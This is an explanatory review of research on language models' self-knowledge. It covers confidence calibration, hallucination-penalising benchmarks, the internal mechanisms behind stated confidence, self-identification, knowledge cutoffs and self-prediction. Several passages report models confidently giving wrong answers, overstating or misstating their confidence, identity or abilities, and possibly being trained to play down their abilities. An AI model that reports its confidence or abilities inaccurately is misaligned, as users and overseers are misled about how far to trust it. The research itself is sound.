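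The models could have better judged when to decline a question by comparing two of their own answers. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without any mention of penalties, this cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of all questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. About two thirds of the answers that the check removed were wrong, compared with 28% of the answers overall, so comparing the two answers helped Gemini identify its errors. This doesn't require privileged access, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same question twice. But it shows that a model can confidently give an answer that it would contradict if asked again.

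### Scores when wrong answers cost points

The best-known current test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

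Models have improved much since then. On the original test, Artificial Analysis later listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. A revised version from October 2026 drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 67, the highest score.

Most of this gain seems to have come from knowing more rather than from better self-knowledge. Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, so its score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. On the older questions, Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong, which also leaves 9%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right (about 12 of 21 percentage points).

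Artificial Analysis calls that last proportion the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. Next is LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 8%. A very small model can answer few questions correctly, but it can get a low rate by declining nearly all of them. A model that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of 0% without any self-knowledge, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of right answers.

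A model can also start answering more questions without getting better at judging which of its answers are right. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. The change seems to reflect a lower threshold for answering rather than better judgment.

### Calibration and discrimination

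Declining is a yes-or-no decision. A stated probability conveys more, and researchers have several ways of scoring it, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise for every other level. To measure how far it falls short, the tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates

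calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It is the average of

(stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if the model is always surer of its right answers and 0.5 if its confidence is no help in telling them apart.

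Suppose a model gives 100 answers, says it is 90% sure of each, and gets 70 right. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25. If the model had said 70% every time, the Brier score would have been 0.21 and the calibration error zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check, because it was the same for all of them. The last row of the table shows a model with the same 70 right answers whose confidence partly separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

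| What the model states | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The model that always says 70% is like the stuck speedometer. Its statements are accurate as a group, but it would have said 70% about any answer, right or wrong. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore be right by accident, and discrimination is better evidence that it isn't. But discrimination doesn't show whether the confidence levels are accurate. If a model adds ten points to every confidence level, its calibration gets worse, but its discrimination stays the same because it still ranks its answers in the same order.

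Good discrimination doesn't prove that a model has special knowledge of itself either. Anyone can guess that a chatbot is more likely to know the capital of France than the birthday of a minor 18th-century composer. A model that based its confidence only on how obscure each question sounded would discriminate fairly well, and so would an observer model using the same rule.

### What models say about their confidence

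A model can express confidence in at least three ways, which don't always match. One is the probability the network assigns to the words of its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Each added token usually lowers this product, so researchers often correct for length. A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 80% sure", or show it in its behaviour by hedging, declining to answer or passing the question to someone else. Chatbot users normally see only the words, so a model with well-calibrated token probabilities can still mislead them.

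In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These trained predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

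Chatbots' stated confidence is often much worse calibrated. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, post-training tends to damage calibration even when it improves accuracy. They checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

Small models hardly vary their stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the trained numbers in the network) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 4B, did so on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but got only 57% right. Its discrimination was 0.55, barely better than chance. The sceptic is largely correct about models like this, because even when Gemma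 is right, it would almost always have stated the same confidence in a wrong answer.

A larger model's stated confidence can track its accuracy on one set of questions and not on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer twelve factual questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It gave 100 eleven times and 95 once, and Oliveira counts eight of the answers as right. (The automatic grader rejected at least one correct answer because it included a middle initial.) On another 24 questions, with a scale from 1 to 10, Flash's confidence rose and fell with its accuracy. The samples are tiny, and both the questions and the scale changed, so the cause of the difference isn't clear. But an average over many kinds of question could easily hide a set on which stated confidence doesn't track accuracy.

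*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) has the best comparison for more capable models. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each model first saw only the question and estimated its chance of solving it. The model then answered the question. Finally, it was given a new prompt containing the question and its answer, and it estimated the chance that the answer was right.

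| Model and subject | Calibration error, before answering | Calibration error, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
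| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Most of the discrimination scores are clearly above 0.5 but far from 1, so these models' statements carry some information about whether the models are right. On trivia, Claude is fairly well calibrated but only moderately good at picking out its mistakes. GPT-5.4 is better at spotting its mistakes in mathematics than in trivia, even though its calibration is worse in mathematics.

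Models usually judge whether they are right better after they have answered. In mathematics, Claude could tell which problems it got right only after solving them. This suggests that it was judging the written solution more than its own abilities. If so, another model might judge the same solution just as well. In logic, however, Claude did worse on both measures after answering.

Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, and had native speakers write 201 new questions about local events. Translation made little difference to calibration, but the local questions made it substantially worse. The local questions changed how much the models knew about what they were asked, which brings this close to the counterfactual test, but the models' stated confidence didn't change to match.

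### Where the number comes from

For a model's stated confidence to be accurate by more than chance, something inside the model has to vary with whether the answer is right, and the stated confidence has to depend on that signal. In 2026, several groups looked inside models to test which of these conditions hold.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model works out its confidence while it is answering or only when it has to state it. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of Cacioli's model. Their prompt contained a question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and, a little later, "Confidence:", after which the model stated its confidence. The model's activations at the line break can't depend on anything later in the prompt. If the model formed its confidence only at the colon, changing those activations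 should not affect the confidence it states.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was large, and it was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect was strongest in the later layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model had stored its confidence estimate at the line break and retrieved it from there. The same change one token after the line break had no effect.

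Those activations might have stored the content of the answer instead of the model's confidence in it. To rule this out, the researchers copied activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, leaving the question and answer unchanged. This lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two cases with the same confidence caused some disturbance but no comparable rise or fall. The stored estimate also predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone, so the model wasn't just reporting how probable the answer's tokens were.

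Gemma's stated confidence depends on a particular internal estimate, and changing the estimate changes the stated confidence. At least for this model, then, the number isn't just one that sounds suitable. But Gemma's discrimination was 0.71, which means it was often surer of a wrong answer than of a right one. The experiments also don't establish privileged access, because the model forms its estimate from the question and the text of the answer, and an observer has both.

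In smaller models, the link between the internal signal and the confidence they state looks much weaker. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations while a model answered questions with no mention of confidence, and trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict how often the model would get each question right over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated 0.80 with the model's actual success rate. A second probe could predict the confidence the model would state. But the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, with a similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

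Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it. If so, a correct statement of confidence from one of these models may well be accidental, even though its activations contain the information needed for a grounded one. The geometry alone doesn't establish this, because readings along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated if the activations tend to vary along both at once. The probe also reads the activations from outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information for anything.

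Miao and Ungar's other experiments strengthen the case. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the directions for confidence and accuracy were largely opposite, with a similarity of −0.63. Miao and Ungar in effect supplied the missing connection by using the probe's reading to adjust the activations behind the stated number, which cut calibration error to between a seventh and a quarter of its original level.

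Something may also inflate the confidence that models report. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with 3 billion parameters answer questions and then rate their confidence in their answers. Where a model was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one and asked for the rating again. In some cases, the model gave the correct answer a much lower rating than it had given its own wrong answer.

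Zhao and colleagues used these cases to trace which connections inside the network favoured high ratings over low ones. Removing about 3,000 of the more than half a million connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the effect. Much the same components were involved for different sets of questions, which suggests a general tendency to overstate confidence. An overstated report can still be grounded, but the cases where confidence fell when the right answer was put in are worse, because the rating moved in the wrong direction.

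Adjusting the components Zhao and colleagues had found reduced Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.57 to about 0.02, with a Brier score of 0.16. But a model that was right 20% of the time and always gave 20% as its confidence would have a calibration error of 0 and the same Brier score, so we can't tell from these two figures whether Llama got better at recognising its mistakes or just became less confident about everything.

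### Does rewarding calibration work?

Since ordinary grading encourages guessing, an obvious remedy is to reward models for stating their confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026). Their models give an answer and a confidence, and the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error from the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the average reward is

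p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in brackets is smallest when q equals p, and the average reward is then p². If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.45 if it states 90% confidence and 0.49 if it states 70%. Because p² grows with p, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so it can't increase its reward by giving bad answers and admitting that they are bad.

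Damani and colleagues found that this training substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question the models hadn't trained on. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made calibration worse on such questions. The result bears on the sceptical argument that no stage of training gives a model a reason to use information about itself, because this training directly rewards using any signal that predicts the model's own errors. But it doesn't favour internal signals over external ones, so a model could also earn the reward by learning which topics it tends to get wrong.

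Cacioli tried a simpler method on Gemma 3 4B, with less success. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then trained the model to state those targets. He had publicly registered his method and criteria for failure before collecting any evaluation data.

It failed by those rules. Discrimination fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. This happened because Cacioli, following the plan, had kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. Almost all the remaining targets were near 95%, so the model learned to output 95%.

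He then ran the training again with all 2,000 questions, and discrimination on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. It stayed at 0.50 when he shuffled the targets so that they no longer matched the questions, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The trained model almost always gave either 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it gave 95%, and 22% of the time when it gave 5%. It had learned to separate likely answers from unlikely ones, but its numbers were still too extreme in both directions, and its trivia accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training.

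Cacioli calls the second result exploratory because he changed the method after the first one failed. He doesn't claim that training gave Gemma a new ability to monitor itself. Before any training, a probe on its activations already separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of up to 0.84. Training may have connected some of that information to Gemma's words, or it may have taught Gemma which questions are hard for a model of its size. An observer model trained on the same questions and targets could help distinguish these explanations.

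### Observations without an answer key

All of these measures need someone to mark each answer right or wrong, but much of what people want from a model isn't simply right or wrong. For example, an analyst who reads a long set of results has to decide which of them matter. The statement "performance varied between conditions" is nearly always true but rarely useful because, like the answer "in the 19th century", it is too vague.

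Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain why the usual measures fit such work badly. When many different answers are acceptable, there is no single wording whose probability a tester could look up, and correctness is harder to define. A tester can grade every response as either right or wrong, but that loses much of the difference between a sharp analysis and a dull one. As a first step, researchers have grouped a model's responses by meaning instead of wording, so that ten versions of the same claim count as agreement. But a model's responses could all state that performance varied between conditions and still miss the result that mattered.

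When researchers have no answer key, they often have one model grade another's work, but a grader with badly calibrated confidence will produce biased rankings. Models may also be poor judges of their own work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which chat models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

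## Do models know which model they are and what they can do?

A model can usually name itself inside the Claude or ChatGPT app because the company's system prompt contains the name. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI "Which AI model do you think you are?" without a system prompt. He used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and let each model give several guesses, each with a probability weight.

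The models got their family right, so Claude models identified themselves as Claude, but they couldn't tell their tier or version. For Claude, the tiers include Anthropic's small Haiku, mid-sized Sonnet and large Opus, and the versions include Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. These results come from quick experiments that a single author published on 5 December 2026, and the details may not hold up. But the general pattern is what one would expect from the way companies build models.

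A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, often months before the company releases the model. The text can describe the model's predecessors at length, but it can't include reviews of the model itself and often doesn't include the model's name. Developers can teach the model a name in post-training. They have more reason to teach the family name, which stays the same across releases, than the version, which they can put in the system prompt.

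The family name is then a description the model learned in training. It is accurate, but another company's model would give the same name if its developers had trained it on the same example conversations. DeepSeek-V3 has introduced itself as ChatGPT. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models in conversations designed to make them misstate their identity, and those that claimed another maker mostly named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People write most about those companies' chatbots, so a model could have picked up the names from ordinary web pages. Its developers could also have trained it on a rival chatbot's answers, which sometimes include the rival's name. The wrong name alone doesn't show which happened.

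An outsider can do much better by looking at a model's behaviour. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by comparing their one-word answers with stored profiles of known models. In one test it correctly matched all ten models queried under code names, though with only ten models the true success rate could be as low as 69%. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried a similar task, identifying which model had written a piece of text, and were poor at recognising their own. They overwhelmingly guessed GPT or Claude models, even when the prompt listed all ten candidates. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the outsider has a profile of each model and a model may have seen little of its own writing. But it shows that a model's output can contain enough information to identify it without the model being able to use that information.

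### When the answer is in the prompt

When *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o for its system prompt, the prompt it disclosed began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." A model with that sentence in its context needs no self-knowledge to say that it is ChatGPT, because it can read the answer there.

The counterfactual test is easy to run here because the tester can change the prompt without changing the model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* did this to study whether models favour themselves, telling some models their real identity and others that they were a rival model. If a model adopts whichever name the prompt contains, its answer depends on the prompt and not on the underlying network.

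The answer can still be useful. If Anthropic replaces one version of Claude with another and updates the prompt, the model's answer changes too, so users learn something true. But that information comes from Anthropic, so users should trust it as much as they trust whoever wrote the prompt. A dishonest reseller could run a cheap model under a prompt naming an expensive one, and asking the model would probably not expose the fraud, but an outside test might. When *Forty Questions* gave 14 models the instruction "You are Ava, a friendly assistant", it still picked the right profile out of 94 in 91% of cases, using 31 questions asked four times each. Without a system prompt, it was right every time.

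Deployment also affects how models describe themselves. Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases like "I feel" with the template than without it. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controlled the disclaimers. Adding it made the models disclaim as if the template were there, while adding a random direction of the same size had little effect.

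A model that denies having feelings in a chat window may talk about them when someone removes a few chat-formatting markers, even though its weights are the same. Neither answer deserves special trust. Comparisons of two models' self-descriptions need to use the same prompt and format for both, because a difference in format may otherwise explain a difference in the answers.

"Which model are you?" also has more than one reasonable answer. *The Artificial Self* points out that an AI can identify with a persona or a whole model family instead of one set of trained weights, and that telling it which identity to adopt can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A model that answers "Claude" is correct, but a user who wants to know whether they are paying for Haiku or Opus needs a more specific answer.

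### Where a model's knowledge stops

A model's knowledge cutoff matters when researchers test whether it can forecast. If a bank asks a model to predict inflation in June 2023, the model may already remember the figure. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FinDendro to test whether models can tell what they already know as of a given date. It has 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation and exchange rates, the share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

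Each fact becomes four multiple-choice prompts. The first asks for the value. The second asks the model to recall it and lists every candidate value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model is guessing. The third asks for a prediction, with a similar choice between already knowing the outcome and not knowing it. The fourth adds an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month.

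Some of these questions are easy to get right without knowing the answer. Last month's figure is often close to this month's, and the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of the months in the sample. Qian and colleagues therefore scored numerical facts only where repeating last month's value would be wrong, and gave rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. That leaves 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%. The table compares each model's accuracy on these facts with how often, across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know the answer when asked to recall it.

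| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The two small Qwen models claim far more knowledge than they have, while GPT-5 claims far less. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct.

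GPT-5's denials aren't necessarily false, however. Someone can honestly say they don't know a share price to the cent and still recognise it in a list of four. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them. Its claims and accuracy were much closer for interest-rate decisions, which have only three possible outcomes. This difference fits the idea that a strict standard for knowing may explain part of the gap. Even so, the bank would still mistake remembered prices for forecasts.

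GPT-5 seems to know when its knowledge ends. Its accuracy drops after the third quarter of 2024 and its claims to know stop in the same quarter, which matches the September 2024 cutoff OpenAI gives. Of the 1,340 scored facts, it claimed to know 54% of those from before that point and essentially none from after it. But a model that had only learned that its cutoff was September 2024 could produce the same pattern by comparing that date with the one in each question.

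Llama may be doing this. Its accuracy falls to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still reports knowledge until early 2023, which is closer to Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. The stated cutoff describes the training text, and a model can retain very little from the last years of that text. The size of the gap between measured and reported knowledge depends on the threshold used to define where knowledge ends. With a different threshold, Llama's gap is still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grows from one quarter to six.

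After adjusting for the period each fact comes from, GPT-4o is 39 percentage points more accurate on facts it claims to know than on the others, and GPT-5 is 18 points more accurate. A remembered date therefore can't fully explain these claims, and the models have some information about which facts they know. As with stated confidence, though, an observer might predict the models' accuracy just as well by judging how obscure each fact is.

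A prompt can easily change such claims. When told to answer as of an earlier date, GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome in 1% of answers, down from 39%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, though DeepSeek's rose slightly. GPT-5 may only have been pretending not to know, as the instruction asked, but it had not forgotten anything.

### Forecasting success on a task

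Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher chances to the tasks they solved than to those they failed.

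In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed, so it should accept only when its chance of success was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

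The models saw the result of each contract they accepted before deciding on the next. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose. Accepting half at random would have earned nothing, so it must have been using a modest ability to tell which contracts it could fulfil. It had this ability from the start, and the ability didn't improve. Even after nine contracts, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%. Their decisions were mostly sensible given their forecasts, so they lost money because of the forecasts.

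Working through a task does not reliably help a model judge whether it will succeed. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that take many steps, and asked for a new forecast after every step. Only four models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) likewise found that agents were less well calibrated after doing a task than before it, perhaps because finished code can look convincing whether or not it works.

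*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) helps show what such forecasts are based on by testing Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on simulated household chores. When the software always picked the most probable next token, the model gave exactly 0.50 as its chance of success at the start of all 64 tasks in a trial. With more random sampling, its confidence over the first few steps distinguished fairly well between tasks it tended to complete and tasks it tended to fail, with a discrimination of about 0.83. Between successful and failed attempts at the same task, however, discrimination was only 0.61 in one set of results and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, in the other. Over all steps it was about 0.65, and a rule that only counted the steps taken so far did better. The model's confidence reflected how hard a chore was but gave little indication of how its own attempt was going.

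### From overestimates to underestimates

Variengien's newer results show the opposite. He asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale, and recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of the index. Hong also found that neither of the top two models met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees on real work, so modesty about real work can be justified, but Variengien asked about index scores.

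The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so models released since 2025 may give lower estimates of their own abilities. The two studies also measured different things, and a model could overestimate its chance of success on a particular task while underestimating its general ability. Or the estimates may have hardly changed while the models improved. A model that always forecasts a 75% success rate is overconfident when it solves half of its tasks and underconfident when it solves 95% of them.

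Some evidence supports this third explanation. Barkan and colleagues cite research in which models' confidence responded less to the difficulty of a question than people's did. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that small models are overconfident on all kinds of task, but large models mainly on difficult ones. Large models would also show this pattern if their forecasts changed too little with difficulty. Settling the matter would require giving the 2025 models and the current ones the same tasks.

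Variengien also gave models access to the web and coding tools so they could test their own abilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models that found their own knowledge cutoff and inferred that they must have been released after that date. This inference is sound, but it concerns release dates, and a model could make it without ever attempting a problem.

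He suggests that models base their view of themselves more on outside evidence, such as what their training text contains about earlier models, than on their own behaviour. The similar scores of Fable and Haiku are good evidence for this. The two models come from the same company and have probably read much the same text about earlier chatbots, but their estimates hardly reflected the large difference in their abilities. The contract experiment is also consistent with this, since the models could see their own failures and still expected to succeed more than half the time.

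A model can't look up a record of its training, which may be why its past results have so little effect on its estimates of what it can do. Training on millions of hard problems makes it better at solving them but doesn't give it any text listing how many it solved.

Even if models have some sense of their own ability, two things could explain why they score themselves low. First, they may not know the scale. The newest models' index scores came out after their training text ended, so a model that knew exactly how good it was might still pick a number that was respectable a year earlier. Second, developers may have rewarded models for playing down their abilities, much as post-training seems to have taught them to say "I'm just an AI".

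Experiments should be able to distinguish these explanations. If the scale is the problem, showing Fable and Haiku an up-to-date list of other models' scores should make their estimates diverge. If modesty is the problem, removing the chat template should raise the estimates, just as it reduced the disclaimers in Maczan's experiment. The most direct test of Variengien's own suggestion would be to train several copies of one pretrained model on different amounts of problem-solving and ask each how good it is. If the stronger copies gave no higher estimates than the weaker ones, any copy that estimated its ability correctly would have done so by chance.

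## Can models predict their own behaviour?

A model has no record of past results from which to estimate its programming ability. It does, however, contain everything that would produce its reply to a particular prompt. If it could work out that reply without writing it down, it could predict what it would do without a record of its past behaviour.

### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward* (ICLR 2025), Binder and colleagues used hypothetical questions to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. In a separate conversation, they asked it for the next country. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o".

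The researchers asked about a property of the reply because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the word "suppose" and answer the question about countries. The model also had to respond without reasoning in writing, because otherwise it could have written "Togo" first and read off the second letter.

Without training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time and Llama 70B 26.4%. Only GPT-4o scored above the base rate, and the difference was slight. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and refusals counted as wrong answers, so these scores may understate what the models could do.

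Binder and colleagues then trained each model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, using the model's actual behaviour as the correct answers. They trained on six kinds of task and tested on six others. To find out whether the models were using anything beyond the examples, they also trained observer models on the same examples. GPT-4o, for instance, learned to predict Llama's behaviour from the examples used to train Llama to predict itself.

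| Model predicted | By itself, untrained | By itself, trained | By a trained observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. With the observer's accuracy as the baseline, Llama's skill is (0.485 − 0.318) / (1 − 0.318) = 0.24, and GPT-4o's is 0.20. GPT-3.5's advantage over its observer was only 0.8 percentage points. More data didn't close the gap between Llama and GPT-4o, whose accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples in a separate check.

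Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change to match. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to ordinary prompts. None of these prompts were hypothetical questions. The training also changed many of GPT-4o's replies to other prompts. On prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

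So the predictions partly followed the behaviour, as grounded reports should. The shift was largest on questions about ethical choices, where predictions matched the new behaviour 76% of the time and the old behaviour 24%. Some of that shift may have a simpler cause. If Claude's replies made GPT-4o warier of greed in general, it might answer no whenever it was asked if it would choose a greedy option, without working out what it would choose. This explanation fits less well for predictions of the second letter of a reply, which still favoured the new behaviour by 33.8% to 23.7%. The results were weaker for Llama, whose predictions about whether its reply would be among certain options matched its old behaviour 70% of the time and its new behaviour 30%.

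Even the trained models could predict little beyond the start of a reply. GPT-4o got the first word right about 62% of the time, the second 15% and the third 9%. Most models couldn't beat the base rate at predicting the length of a reply, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" The training didn't carry over to most related tasks. GPT-4o got better at a test that closely resembled the training, but it didn't consistently improve at other tests of self-knowledge or at coordinating with copies of itself.

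All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies disagree about whether the advantage is general. *Me, Myself, and π* covers ten models without special training, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, the models predicting others had not been trained on those models' behaviour, so they had less information to work from. Llama 3.3 70B was right 60% of the time when predicting one of the first ten words of a reply. This is far better than the trained models in *Looking Inward* did on second and third words, but the prompts were different and may have been easier.

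In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other from the same data, and found no advantage in self-prediction: each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models' size may explain this, since the weakest model in *Looking Inward* had almost no advantage either. The task is also harder, because predicting how an edit would change a reply is more difficult than guessing the reply's first few letters. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models.

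### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suspect that the trained models simulate themselves. When a model reads "Near the summits of Mount", its activations come to favour a next word, such as "Fuji". If a hypothetical question contains the same words and asks for the second letter of the model's next word, the model could do the same work in its earlier layers and then use its later layers to pick out the "u". It would run much of the computation that produces "Fuji" without writing the word.

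This mechanism would explain several of Binder and colleagues' results, though they didn't trace it inside a network. An observer is at a disadvantage because it would have to simulate a different network. Training that changes a model's behaviour also changes the model's simulation of itself. The third word of a reply is hard to predict because a model normally chooses it after writing the first two, but here it has to work out the third word without writing anything first.

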